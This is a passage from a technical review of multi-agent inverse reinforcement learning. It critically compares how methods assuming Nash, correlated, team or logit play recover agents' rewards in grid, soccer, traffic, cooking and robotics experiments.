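In both grid games, agents A and B move at the same time, one step in any of four directions. An agent that walks into a wall stays put, and agents that try to enter the same cell bounce back, except in the bottom row. An agent earns 1 on reaching home, discounted by the time it takes, and the game then stops. The agents have separate homes in the first game and share one in the second, which also has two barriers that each block a downward move half the time. For coordination equilibrium, the researchers changed the reward so that the agents earn something only if they arrive together.

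Team play and Nash play differ in these games when one agent is closer to home. Suppose A is one step away and B is two. If A goes straight home, it earns 1 and B gets nothing. If A spends a turn walking into a wall, both can arrive on the next move and earn γ each, for a total of 2γ. A planner maximizing the total makes A wait whenever γ is above 1/2, but A never waits if it maximizes only its own reward, because γ is less than 1.

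Suppose an observer sees A wait and assumes Nash play. If A's reward is x for arriving together with B and y for arriving alone, waiting is rational only if γx ≥ y. With γ = 0.9, the observer concludes that A gets at least 11 percent more from arriving with B, although the true rewards are equal. No selection rule could lead this observer to the true rewards, because they violate the Nash constraints.

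Lin and colleagues produced demonstrations by training agents with versions of Q-learning, each using a different solution concept. Q-learning improves value estimates through repeated play. They then compared d-MIRL with the inferrer matched to the agents' solution concept and with a single-agent inferrer whose recovered reward depends only on the state and the agent's own action. The table gives the normalized reward error in the first and second games.

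| Demonstrations | Matched inferrer | Single-agent inferrer | d-MIRL (assumes Nash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team play | 0.0015, 0.0002 | 0.061, 0.060 | 0.104, 0.106 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 0.026, 0.026 | 0.409, 0.319 | 0.085, 0.083 |
| Correlated equilibrium | 0.0013, 0.0000 | 0.287, 0.311 | 0.089, 0.083 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0, 0 | 0.271, 0.283 | 0.104, 0.103 |

The matched inferrer wins every row by a wide margin, and Lin and colleagues conclude that their methods perform much better than the baselines.

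The sizes of the errors are harder to judge than their ranking. The printed error formula divides the length of the error vector by the number of entries and takes the square root, whereas a root-mean-squared error would use the squared length. The first game has 72 states and 16 joint actions, so each agent has 1,152 reward entries. If the researchers computed the formula as printed, a score of 0.104 corresponds to an ordinary root-mean-squared error of about 0.37, which is large for rewards between 0 and 1.

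For team play, the researchers also tested how agent B behaved when it planned with each recovered reward while A kept its demonstrated policy. They averaged the squared shortfall in total value over all states. In the first game this average was 0.099 with the matched inferrer's reward, 0.223 with the single-agent reward and 0.197 with the d-MIRL reward. In the second game the averages were 0.00025, 0.179 and 0.202, respectively.

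In the first game, the d-MIRL reward has a larger numerical error than the single-agent reward but leads to slightly better play. The matched reward is almost exact, yet it still leads to a shortfall half as large as the d-MIRL reward's. This may be because several pairs of routes are equally good for the team, and B can run into A if it breaks such a tie differently from the demonstrations.

### How much of the error comes from the assumption

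On Nash demonstrations, d-MIRL is a matched inferrer. It applies the same Nash constraints as the inferrer that Lin and colleagues built for Nash play, and both receive the same policy. One has an error of 0.104 and the other an error of 0. This difference in error comes entirely from the selection rule and the prior knowledge built into it.

In the first game, d-MIRL's error is 0.104 on both Nash and team-play demonstrations. Wrongly assuming Nash play still matters, because A's pause beside its home rules out the true reward for any method that makes that assumption. But d-MIRL is already so far from the true reward on Nash demonstrations that the comparison cannot show how much error the mismatch adds. In the other two rows, where d-MIRL's error is slightly lower, the Nash assumption is probably correct as well. A coordination equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium by definition. Lin and colleagues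 also write each demonstrated policy as two independent strategies, and a correlated equilibrium with independent actions is a Nash equilibrium too.

At least part of the single-agent inferrer's large error on coordination demonstrations comes from the limited class of rewards it can represent. When the agents earn a reward only by arriving together, the reward depends on both agents' actions. The single-agent inferrer cannot represent such a reward, whatever it assumes about play.

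Lin and colleagues test each of their own methods only on its own kind of demonstration. They test the two baselines on every kind, and both baselines choose among rewards differently from the methods they are compared with.

The matched inferrers are also given more information about the game. For team play and coordination equilibrium, the Gaussian priors assume that rewards are sparse, depend only on reaching home, and are affected little or not at all by the other agent's position. These assumptions nearly describe the true rewards. Lin and colleagues cite strong prior information and careful tuning of the penalty weights as explanations for the good results. They also point out that the agents make no accidental errors and that the demonstrations follow exactly the equilibrium the inferrer assumes.

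A further test measured how missing observations affect the Nash inferrer in the first game, where it matches the agents' play. To simulate the missing observations, the researchers replaced the agents' strategies in some of the 72 states with uniformly random choices, so the inferrer had to treat all actions in those states as equally good. Replacing one state raised the error from 0 to 0.052, about half the error of d-MIRL with complete data. Replacing five raised it to 0.061, and replacing ten raised it to 0.116, which is higher than d-MIRL's error with complete data.

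### Soccer and the strength of the prior

The soccer experiments show the prior's effect more directly because they vary the prior while keeping the demonstrations the same. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) introduced the first of these. Two players compete on a board of four rows and five columns. A player can move, stand still or, if it has the ball, shoot, with a chance of scoring that depends on its position. When both players land on the same square, the ball changes hands with a fixed probability, 0.6 in the demonstrations. One player's gain is the other's loss, and both play a minimax equilibrium, in which each does as well as it can against the opponent's best reply.

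The 2014 inferrer assumes that the game is zero-sum and uses a Gaussian prior. The researchers tried three prior guesses about the rewards. The weak guess rewards a player for having the ball anywhere on the board, the medium guess rewards it for having the ball in the column nearest the opponent's goal and for shooting, and the strong guess narrows that column to the goal squares. They combined each guess with two covariance matrices, one that treats all reward entries as independent and a structured one that correlates the rewards for all shots from the same position and gives all other actions in a state the same reward.

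The later study by Lin, Adams and Beling reused the game and nearly the same priors, but its inferrer assumed an adversarial equilibrium and was not given the fact that the rewards sum to zero. Both studies changed the probability that the ball changes hands, then had a player with the inferred reward compete against a player with the true reward. The table shows the percentage of rounds won by the player with the inferred reward when that probability was 0.4, excluding rounds that nobody won. The percentages for the adversarial inferrer are recalculated from its wins and losses over 5,000 rounds.

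| Prior guess and covariance | Zero-sum inferrer | Adversarial inferrer |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, independent | 0% | 0% |
| Weak, structured | 50% | 44% |
| Medium, independent | 38% | 13% |
| Medium, structured | 50% | 50% |
| Strong, independent | 38% | 33% |
| Strong, structured | 49% | 50% |

Changing the prior within a column moves the win rate from 0 to about 50 percent, which is as good as having the true reward. Changing the inferrer within a row has a smaller effect, at most 25 points, and about one point or less with the two best priors. Small differences between columns mean little because the columns come from separate simulations with slightly different weak guesses.

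Results were similar when players using the two inferred rewards played each other directly. When both rewards were inferred with the same prior, the largest gap in any setting was 13 percentage points of all rounds played, in favor of the zero-sum reward. With a structured covariance and a medium or strong guess, the gap was always below one percentage point.

Even these gaps provide little evidence about solution concepts. Lin and colleagues prove that minimax and adversarial equilibria are the same in a zero-sum game, so the adversarial inferrer makes no false assumption about play here. It allows a larger class of rewards because it does not require one player's reward to be the negative of the other's.

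In the 2014 simulations, the player using the weakest prior, a weak guess with independent entries, did worse than a player that chose every action at random. Against the player with the true reward, the random player won 23 percent of the decided rounds, while the player with the weakest prior won none. A plausible reason is that a player rewarded merely for having the ball learns to keep it rather than score.

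The 2014 study suggests that the prior has more influence when players are less likely to lose the ball, since they then dribble to the goal instead of shooting. When the chance of losing the ball in an encounter is 0.2, a player can get past four encounters with probability 0.8⁴, about 41 percent, so it never shoots from positions where shots succeed only 10 or 30 percent of the time. The demonstrations then contain little information about those shots, so the inferred chances of success come mostly from the prior and are less accurate.

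The adversarial inferrer looks much stronger against the baselines. Its player faced the d-MIRL player in 18 combinations of prior and game setting, with 5,000 rounds each, and never lost a round. The single-agent player won rounds against it only with the medium guess and structured covariance. But with the weak guess and independent entries, no player scored in any of these matches, so the adversarial inferrer's advantage disappears when its prior is poor. Minimax play is also Nash play, so d-MIRL again failed even though its assumption was correct.

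An earlier comparison was fairer to the single-agent inferrer. In *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*, Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) gave it the same kinds of prior as the zero-sum inferrer and had players using the two inferred rewards compete for 5,000 rounds. With a structured covariance and either the weak or the strong guess, the player with the zero-sum reward won every decided round. With the medium guess it won only 62 to 77 percent, depending on how easily the ball changed hands.

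The researchers suggest that the single-agent method fails to capture information about the equilibrium, and the constraints show one way this happens. Both methods require that player A could not gain by changing its own actions. The zero-sum method also assumes that A's reward is the negative of B's, so B's choices provide a second set of constraints on the same reward. The single-agent method uses B's choices only as part of A's environment. The zero-sum method's advantage depends on this link between the rewards and would shrink in a game where they were unrelated.

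### Equal scores for Nash and correlated play

In her review, Bergerson considers the Nash and correlated results from the grid games equally accurate. The errors are 0 and 0.0013 in the first game and practically zero for both in the second. She repeats Lin and colleagues' explanations, such as the absence of noise and the strong prior information, and calls for further research to compare the two concepts.

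The equality is weaker evidence than it looks because each inferrer was given only demonstrations from its own solution concept, so neither was tested under a wrong assumption. The inferrers also share an objective, and their constraints are the same when the agents' actions are independent. Bergerson concludes more broadly that generalizations of Nash equilibrium, including correlated equilibrium, are more promising for modeling people. These scores cannot support that conclusion, since the Nash inferrer did at least as well and no people were involved.

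Bergerson describes another experiment, in which researchers added noise to the movements recorded in a simulated two-person task of balancing a ball on a beam. Inference that assumed a cooperative solution held up well, while inference that assumed Nash play got worse once the noise was strong enough. Each method was again given demonstrations that matched the solution concept it assumed, so the result shows how noise affects each method when its assumption is correct, but not which would do better on the other's data.

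### Team play or concern for others

A may wait beside its home because a planner told it to, or because it cares whether B gets home. Suppose A adds α times B's reward to its own. Waiting is then worth γ(1 + α) to A and going home is worth 1, so A waits if α is at least 1/γ − 1, or about 0.11 when γ = 0.9. An observer who sees only that A waits cannot tell whether α is 1/9 or 1.

Two stag hunters who care only about their combined payoff can still get stuck hunting hare. They earn a total of 2 when both hunt hare, and the total falls to 1 if one switches to stag alone. A central planner would send both after the stag, for a total of 4. Seeing both hunt hare would therefore be evidence against central control in this game, but not against altruism.

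Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate an agent's own reward from its concern for others. In their model, agent i in a group of n acts on the reward

Rᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + αᵢ/(n − 1) · Σ rₖ(s, aₖ), summed over the other agents k,

where rᵢ is its intrinsic reward and αᵢ its level of altruism. If everyone has α = −1, the game is zero-sum. If everyone has α = n − 1, all agents share the same reward, as a team does. Conflict and common interest thus become values of a parameter that the observer can estimate, while the theory assumes one solution concept throughout, quantal response equilibrium.

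An observer generally can't identify the agents' intrinsic rewards from a single group, because different intrinsic rewards can lead to the same behavior even when the altruism levels are known. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that seeing each agent in two groups that lead to sufficiently different behavior lets the observer recover the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. An error in αᵢ would have to be offset by changes in the other agents' intrinsic rewards, and the changes that work in one group fail in another. Adding one agent can provide enough groups. The grid games of Lin and colleagues have only two agents, so the observer can't compare groups there.

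To test the idea, Villin and Dimitrakakis generated random three-player games with 512 states and drew the players from a pool of four agents. They scaled the errors so that random guessing has an error of 1. One of their methods assumes quantal response equilibrium, which is how the agents played. Another estimates the agents' policies and then favors rewards under which those policies are nearly optimal, so it tolerates departures from equilibrium.

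Assuming the correct equilibrium helped most when the data were least varied. With a single group, the method that did so had an altruism error of 0.059, compared with 0.352 for the more tolerant method. When the same amount of data was spread over four groups, so that the observer saw the agents with different partners, the tolerant method was more accurate, with an error of 0.024 compared with 0.040. MAMQL, which Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025) designed for games that mix cooperation and competition, had an error of 0.855 even though it was given the true noise level. However, it used only one group, which made its problem harder than the one faced by the best versions of the new methods.

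In a second experiment, three slightly antisocial simulated chefs worked in pairs in a small kitchen. The researchers inferred the chefs' intrinsic rewards, then replaced one chef with an AI partner whose altruism they could set. When the partner used rewards that the tolerant method inferred from all three pairs, it behaved almost as it would have with the true rewards, across the whole range from hostile to helpful. When it used MAMQL's rewards, raising its intended altruism did not help the other chef and sometimes made that chef worse off.

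The proof assumes that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards and that each agent is equally altruistic toward every partner. It would not apply to a chef who helped one colleague and obstructed another, because the chef's altruism would change with the partner.

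## Correlated equilibrium against noisy best response

In the grid games, each new inferrer was tested only on demonstrations that fit its own assumption. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues came closer to testing inferrers on demonstrations that don't fit, by giving the same joint actions to two inferrers that assume correlated equilibrium and one that assumes noisy best response. Their games have two players with two actions each, and the rewards are linear in known features.

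### Three ways to estimate the weights

**ICE**, short for inverse correlated equilibrium, is the linear program of Ratliff and colleagues, which accepts any weights that make the observed frequencies at least approximately a correlated equilibrium. (Waugh and colleagues use the same abbreviation for their maximum-entropy method.)

**CE-ML** looks for the weights under which the observed actions are most probable, assuming that some correlated equilibrium produced them. It relies on the five corners that the set of correlated equilibria has in these games. For any candidate weights w, the positions of the corners depend on one ratio per player. At the crossing this ratio is (c − l)/g, the extra cost of a crash compared with the gain from going alone. CE-ML then describes play as a mixture of the corners,

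σ(w, y) = Σ yᵥ σᵥ(w), summed over the five corners v,

where the mixture weights yᵥ are nonnegative and add up to 1. It searches for the w and y that maximize the product of σ(w, y)[a] over all observed joint actions a.

In a single fixed game, CE-ML is often no more informative than ICE. At the crossing, if g = 1 and c − l = 2/9, the crash-free corner matches the demonstrated 45, 45 and 10 percent exactly, so CE-ML can put all its mixture weight there. If c − l = 1 instead, the crash-free corner gives each of the three outcomes a probability of 1/3. CE-ML can still match the demonstrations by putting weight 0.3 on that corner and 0.35 on each of the two corners where the same driver always goes. The two games make the data equally probable, as does every other game with g = 1 and c − l above 2/9.

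The same holds for any fixed game of this type. No model can make the data more probable than one that reproduces the observed frequencies exactly, and CE-ML can do so for precisely those weights under which the frequencies are a correlated equilibrium. ICE accepts the same weights. The two methods differ when sampling error pushes the frequencies outside the set of correlated equilibria, or when the payoffs change from one meeting to the next. Otherwise, if they return different weights, both results must come from the same set of acceptable weights, and Aguirre Salazar and colleagues do not say how either program selects from it.

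**LBR-ML** replaces the signal with simultaneous logit responses to the other player's last action. Suppose player 1 takes its first action with probability s₁ if player 2 last took its first action, and with probability s₂ otherwise. Let t₁ and t₂ be the corresponding probabilities for player 2. In the long run the players take their first actions with probabilities x and y that satisfy

x = y s₁ + (1 − y) s₂ and y = x t₁ + (1 − x) t₂.

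LBR-ML then searches for the weights and precisions that make the observed actions most probable under this long-run distribution.

In the long-run distribution, the players' actions at a given meeting are independent, so both take their first actions with probability xy, player 1 alone does so with probability x(1 − y), and so on. If the actions are independent at one meeting, they are also independent at the next, because player 1's next action depends only on player 2's current one, and player 2's next action depends only on player 1's. The process converges to the same distribution from every starting point, including independent ones, so that distribution must itself be independent. Player 1's action is still related to player 2's action at the previous meeting, but because actions within a meeting are uncorrelated, LBR-ML cannot reproduce a crossing where drivers take turns and never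 crash.

It also treats the observations as independent draws and so discards their order, which would be the most useful evidence under its own assumption. A record of who did what after whom would reveal s₁, s₂, t₁ and t₂ directly. Without the order, a fixed game gives only x and y.

### Chicken with known weights

In the first experiment, the true weights were 0.3 and 0.7 for one player and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues computed the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium and drew joint actions from it, so ICE and CE-ML were matched and LBR-ML was mismatched. The table gives the mean absolute error of the weights.

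| Samples | ICE | CE-ML | LBR-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.155 |
| 1,000 | 0.133 | 0.114 | 0.433 |
| 2,000 | 0.126 | 0.084 | 0.131 |

Guessing 0.5 for every weight, without using the data, would give an error of 0.15. With 2,000 samples, ICE and LBR-ML do only slightly better than that, and their errors differ by 0.005. CE-ML is the only method that improves much with more data. The study reports a single error for each sample size, with no repeated draws, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement is due to chance.

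LBR-ML's error at 1,000 samples is nearly three times that of the blind guess. The researchers link the jump to the fitted precision λ, which was 2 for both players at that sample size, compared with 0.5 or 1 at the others. They argue that a higher λ makes play more deterministic and the estimates more sensitive to sampling noise. A simpler possibility is that the error depends on which λ the search selects, because the data cannot separate λ from the size of the weights unless something else fixes one of them. Every fitted precision in the study is 0.5, 1, 2 or 3, which suggests that the search tried only a few values.

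In the Chicken results, the mismatched inferrer does worst at every sample size, as expected. But at 2,000 samples it does barely worse than ICE, and at 1,000 samples its disadvantage may have little to do with correlation.

### Traffic with known weights

The second experiment used SUMO, a traffic simulator. Two cars approach an intersection at right angles, with no lights or signs, and each driver goes or waits. The payoffs depend on how soon each car would arrive, how close together they would arrive, and baseline preferences. Each driver has eight weights that add up to 1, and the largest is 0.90 for one driver and 0.94 for the other. The researchers again drew the actions from the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium.

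| Samples | ICE | CE-ML | LBR-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.111 | 0.019 | 0.041 |
| 1,000 | 0.111 | 0.017 | 0.040 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.017 | 0.043 |

Here the mismatched LBR-ML has a much lower error than the matched ICE. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues call this interesting, and it is probably the most useful result in the study. With 2,000 samples, switching from ICE to CE-ML, which also assumes correlated equilibrium, lowers the error by 0.094. Switching from CE-ML to LBR-ML, which also uses maximum likelihood but assumes a different solution concept, raises the error by only 0.026. In this game, changing the estimator therefore affects the error more than three times as much as changing the solution concept.

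ICE's score is also poor in absolute terms. Setting all sixteen weights to zero would give a mean error of 0.125. ICE compares better on root-mean-squared error, at 0.144 against about 0.33 for all zeros, so it does find part of the two dominant weights. More data did not change ICE's error, as one would expect if the error comes from the choice among acceptable weights and not from sampling noise.

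LBR-ML does so well even though the correlation was present and it cannot represent it. At 2,000 samples, CE-ML put 93 percent of its mixture weight on the two partly coordinated corners and the remaining 7 percent on a corner where the same driver always goes. If p and q are the probabilities of the two outcomes in which exactly one driver goes, and r and s are those of the other two outcomes, then pq is at least four times rs in any such mixture. Independent choices would make the two products equal.

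A likely explanation is that the payoffs changed with the arrival times. The same weights must then explain behavior in many slightly different games, and much of the evidence about them comes from how often each driver goes as the arrival times change. Both assumptions predict that a driver will go more readily when going has a higher payoff, so an observer can learn the weights from these changes even if it is wrong about how the two drivers coordinate. All three methods did poorly in the Chicken game, which never changed. The study does not test this explanation, which would require running the traffic experiment with fixed arrival times.

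### Traffic with and without signals

In the third experiment, a device drew joint actions from a correlated equilibrium and privately told each driver what to do, and the drivers obeyed. Given 500 observations, CE-ML predicted 86.4 percent of actions correctly and ICE predicted 41.8 percent. CE-ML put all its mixture weight on one partly coordinated corner. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues state that CE-ML had the lowest parameter error. However, they give no error figures for this experiment and did not run LBR-ML on it.

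Accuracy is a weak measure here because it depends on how predictable the play is. In the earlier crossing example, an observer who knew the exact frequencies could predict the joint outcome correctly only 45 percent of the time. ICE and CE-ML used the same data, so the comparison between them still favors CE-ML. But both assume correlated equilibrium, so the gap is another difference between estimators.

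The fourth experiment removed the signal and let the simulated drivers choose independently, with some randomness. LBR-ML predicted 72.6 percent of 500 actions correctly. Its accuracy was the same with both precisions fixed at 1 as with the estimated precisions of 1 and 3, but the estimated version came closer to the observed frequencies.

The researchers conclude that LBR-ML is more robust when coordination is absent. They say ICE and CE-ML no longer fit well because the behavior violates their assumptions, but give no accuracy for either on these data. Yet they report that CE-ML puts all its mixture weight on the mixed Nash equilibrium, which is also a correlated equilibrium. In a fixed game like the crossing, any pair of independent frequencies strictly between 0 and 1 is the mixed equilibrium for some payoffs, so CE-ML could reproduce such data perfectly. It may well have done worse than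 LBR-ML when the arrival times varied, but readers can't tell without the missing accuracy figures.

A larger gap is that none of the four experiments used data from logit players with known weights. The experiments tested an observer who wrongly assumes logit play but not one who wrongly assumes correlated equilibrium, so the results do not show which mistake is worse.

### MA-GAIL and three classes of reward

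The corner formulas work only for two players with two actions each. For larger games, researchers have mostly used neural networks that learn from sampled play. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first method of this kind for general Markov games, MA-GAIL, which extends a single-agent method called GAIL.

MA-GAIL trains policy networks against a discriminator network, which learns to distinguish demonstrated actions from the policies' actions. Each policy earns reward for actions that the discriminator misclassifies as demonstrated. Training alternates between the two kinds of network until, ideally, the discriminator does no better than chance. The discriminator's scores serve as the inferred reward.

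Song and colleagues start from Nash equilibrium and handle equilibrium selection by assuming that agents play the most random equilibrium and that it is unique. But the algorithm they run uses little of this. They set the weight on randomness to zero and train each learned policy alongside the other learned policies, since the demonstrators are not available as partners. The resulting procedure makes each agent visit the same situations and take the same actions as its demonstrator, without checking whether any agent could gain by deviating.

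The method comes in three variants, and their names invite confusion with solution concepts:

- The *centralized* variant assumes that all agents share one reward.
- The *decentralized* variant gives each agent its own discriminator and assumes nothing about how the rewards are related.
- The *zero-sum* variant assumes two sides with opposite rewards.

These are reward classes, and all three are derived starting from Nash play, so a difference between their scores doesn't show whether the agents act as a team or independently. The distinction still affects what the method can learn. At the crossing, a pair of discriminators that each receive only one driver's actions would fail to distinguish the demonstrators from two independent drivers who each go 45 percent of the time, although these drivers crash in 20 percent of meetings and the demonstrators never do. A discriminator that receives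 both drivers' actions would detect the crashes.

The experiments tested the method in simple two-dimensional worlds. In cooperative navigation, three agents have to cover three landmarks. In cooperative communication, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal but cannot move, and a listener can move but does not know the goal. The table shows the average true reward after training on 200 or 400 demonstrated episodes. The single-agent version trains each agent with GAIL while the others follow policies copied from the demonstrations. Behavior cloning copies the demonstrated action for each situation.

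| | Navigation, 200 | Navigation, 400 | Communication, 200 | Communication, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized MA-GAIL | −23.10 | −15.30 | −7.11 | −7.09 |
| Decentralized MA-GAIL | −25.61 | −15.55 | −8.06 | −7.34 |
| Single-agent GAIL | −39.21 | −18.76 | −11.06 | −9.44 |
| Behavior cloning | −43.10 | −25.83 | −13.25 | −10.00 |

The demonstrators earn −13.50 in navigation and −6.22 in communication, while agents that act at random earn −128.13 and −62.49. The centralized variant scores higher than the decentralized one throughout, including in the runs with 100 and 300 episodes. Song and colleagues attribute this to its better prior, since the agents in these tasks do share a reward. But the lead is small, at 2.5 points in navigation with 200 episodes. The averages come from 100 episodes whose scores have a standard deviation of about 12, so chance could easily produce a lead of that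 size.

Single-agent GAIL falls much further behind, particularly with 200 episodes. This gap may not be due only to treating the other agents as part of the environment, because the training partners also differed. Each single-agent GAIL agent learned to work with imperfect copies of the demonstrators and then played with agents that had trained separately, while MA-GAIL's agents learned together.

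In a chase where three slow predators pursue faster prey, prey from each method faced predators trained by behavior cloning. Decentralized prey scored highest at −85.0, followed by zero-sum prey at −89.4, single-agent prey at −90.6, centralized prey at −91.4 and cloned prey at −93.2. The decentralized agent also scored highest in a Keep-Away game. The ranking in the chase fits the idea that a shared reward is a poor assumption for opponents. But with standard deviations between 42 and 64 over 100 episodes, the gap between decentralized and centralized prey is smaller than its standard error.

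Researchers still use the distinction between centralized and decentralized discriminators. *DecompGAIL* (2025), a method for simulating realistic traffic, uses decentralized discriminators because they better resemble how human drivers decide. It then adds the rewards of nearby drivers to each driver's own.

### MA-AIRL and rewards from logit play

Once the play learned by MA-GAIL matches the demonstrations, the optimal discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. This amounts to a constant reward, so the discriminator is useless as a reward function. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) makes this objection and proposes MA-AIRL, which assumes noisy best response.

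In their solution concept, the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium, the agents in a given state take turns picking actions with logit probabilities that depend on what the others are currently doing. After enough turns, the distribution of joint actions stabilizes, and the agents' actual play is a draw from that distribution.

Players' actions can become correlated when they respond in turn, but not when they respond simultaneously, as in LBR-ML. In the earlier crossing with g = λ = 1 and a gap of 2.13, a driver goes 73 percent of the time in response to the other driver waiting and about 11 percent of the time in response to the other going. The table shows the long-run outcomes under each kind of timing.

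| | One driver goes | Both wait | Both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous responses (LBR-ML) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Responses in turn (MA-AIRL) | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Both rows have the same payoffs, precision and response rule, so an observer's assumption of "noisy best response" does not determine whether the drivers will crash in a fifth of their meetings or a twentieth.

Computing the probability of a joint action under this concept is too hard in large games. Yu and colleagues replace it with the product of each agent's probability given the others' actions, a substitute that leads to the same answer when the data are plentiful. They then approximate that product with another contest between policies and discriminators. This time the discriminator for agent i has a prescribed form,

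Dᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(fᵢ) + qᵢ(aᵢ | s)),

where qᵢ is the learned policy and fᵢ is a function that the network learns. At the point where D = 1/2 everywhere, exp(fᵢ) equals qᵢ, so fᵢ is the logarithm of the agent's action probability, in line with the logit equation at λ = 1. The method also splits f into a reward estimate g and a shaping term, γh(s′) − h(s), so that g is less likely to absorb shaping.

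The practical algorithm drops most of the interaction that distinguishes the concept. Each learned policy depends only on the state, so agents choose independently within a state. The learned reward estimate depends on the state and the agent's own action. Applying the logit equation to each agent separately would give much the same formula.

Yu and colleagues compared MA-AIRL with MA-GAIL on the two cooperative tasks and on Keep-Away. They trained the demonstrators by reinforcement learning on the true rewards, recorded 200 episodes of 50 steps each, and started both methods from policies copied from these episodes. They measured the true reward the learned policies earned and the correlation between inferred and true rewards, which was stronger for MA-AIRL than for MA-GAIL.

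The comparison is nominally between noisy best response and Nash equilibrium, but the methods also differ in the form of the discriminator, the shaping term, and the quantity used as the reward. MA-GAIL's reward signal should fade as training succeeds, whatever solution concept the agents follow, so it would probably have lost even on demonstrations from exact Nash play. It is also unclear whether either method's assumption matched the demonstrators, which were trained networks, because nobody checked whether their play was closer to Nash or to logit.

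### MAMQL and the role of training

*Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* (Jeon, Barde and colleagues, 2020) described MA-AIRL as needing too many samples and as untested beyond a few agents. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) introduced an alternative, MAMQL, which keeps logit play but drops the adversarial training between policies and discriminators.

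For each agent, MAMQL learns a value Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) that averages over what the other agents might do:

Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = E[Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)], with a₋ᵢ drawn from the others' policies.

The agent's policy is the logit rule applied to Q̄ᵢ. The method adjusts the values until the policies account for the demonstrations, using an objective from IQ-Learn, a single-agent method, and then fits a reward function to the values. Each agent responds to the others' average behavior, as in a quantal response equilibrium. Haynam and colleagues take their condition from MA-AIRL, but in MA-AIRL's theory agents respond to the others' actual actions.

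They tested MAMQL on three simulated tasks:

- In Gems, two agents collect gems on a grid. A gem of an agent's own color is worth 1, and a purple gem is worth six times as much but requires both agents to stand on purple gems at the same moment.
- In Overcooked, two cooks prepare onion soup, and both earn 10 whenever either of them delivers one.
- In the driving task, four cars cross an intersection. A driver earns 2 for arriving and loses 4 for crashing.

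The table gives average true reward over 1,000 episodes, per agent for Gems and in total for the other two. "Separate" IQ-Learn treats each agent on its own. In "joint" IQ-Learn, each agent's value function takes all agents' actions as input.

| | Gems | Overcooked | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| Joint IQ-Learn | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
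| Separate IQ-Learn | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL almost matches the demonstrators in Gems and driving and earns a little over half as much as they do in Overcooked. MA-AIRL does very badly, and in Gems and driving it scores below even behavior cloning, which gets about 4.5 and −0.14. Both methods assume logit play, so the solution concept can hardly explain a gap this large. Training seems the most likely cause, since MAMQL converged in 4,000 to 13,000 episodes, while MA-AIRL is listed at 100,000 on every task.

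The comparison with separate IQ-Learn is more informative because it shares an objective with MAMQL. Haynam and colleagues show that Q̄ᵢ is the value function of a single agent whose partners keep their policies fixed. In theory, a single-agent method whose partners behave like the demonstrators should therefore find the same answer as MAMQL. In practice, separate IQ-Learn never delivered a soup. The most likely reason is that MAMQL's agents train together and each agent's values adjust to its partners' changing policies, though the study did not isolate this factor.

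MAMQL's inferred rewards also had a mean squared error, measured against the true rewards, 3 to 300 times lower than the baselines'. This measure counts constant shifts as errors, so part of the difference may be harmless. The demonstrators were trained networks, not logit players with a known λ, and in Gems they had received extra reward during training for approaching purple gems. Their behavior may therefore reflect a reward slightly different from the one used for scoring.

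Even perfect training would leave much of MAMQL's reward undetermined, because logit play reveals only averages over the other agents' actions. In Gems, each agent has five actions, so a state has 25 joint actions, and the reward function needs a value for each. The averages supply only five equations per agent, leaving twenty degrees of freedom that depend on the regularizer and on the values the network happens to produce.

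## Nash and cooperative assumptions in driving and robotics

In the traffic simulation of Aguirre Salazar and colleagues, a driver can only go or wait. Real drivers steer and accelerate continuously, and robotics researchers model this as a dynamic game. A joint state xₜ holds the positions and speeds of all agents, each agent applies a control such as a steering angle or an acceleration, and the controls determine the next state. Roboticists usually write objectives as costs to minimize, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The observer infers a few cost weights, for example how much a driver minds leaving the lane compared with braking.

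### Committing in advance or reacting

In a dynamic game, "Nash equilibrium" can mean several things, depending on what the agents observe while they play. In an open-loop Nash equilibrium, each agent observes only the initial state and commits to a sequence of controls. No agent could lower its cost by committing to another sequence while the others keep theirs. In a feedback Nash equilibrium, each agent follows a rule that maps the current state to a control, and the rules must also form an equilibrium from every later state, including states the agents never reach. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) treats these as two extremes in who observes what.

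Two robots pushing a cart toward a mark show why the difference matters for inference. The cart starts 9 meters away. Each robot first pushes it 3 meters, then 1 meter, so the distance falls from 9 to 3 to 1. Each robot's cost is

a·d₁² + b·d₂² + p₁² + p₂²,

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances after the first and second pushes, and p₁ and p₂ are the robot's own pushes. The observer wants to know a and b.

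At the second push, the cost of a little more effort must equal the saving it brings, so b·d₂ = p₂ and b = 1 under either kind of Nash play. The inferred value of a differs because the robots reason differently at the first push. An open-loop robot takes its partner's pushes as fixed, so pushing harder now shortens both later distances. Balancing effort against savings gives 3a + b = 3, so a = 2/3. A feedback robot accounts for the fact that, with b = 1, each robot will next push a third of whatever distance remains. Its remaining cost is then (a + 2/9)·d₁², which gives a = 7/9. This value is higher because the robot expects its partner to make up part of the difference if it pushes less, so it must put more weight on the first distance to push as hard as it did.

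| Assumption | Weight a on d₁ | Weight b on d₂ |
|---|---|---|
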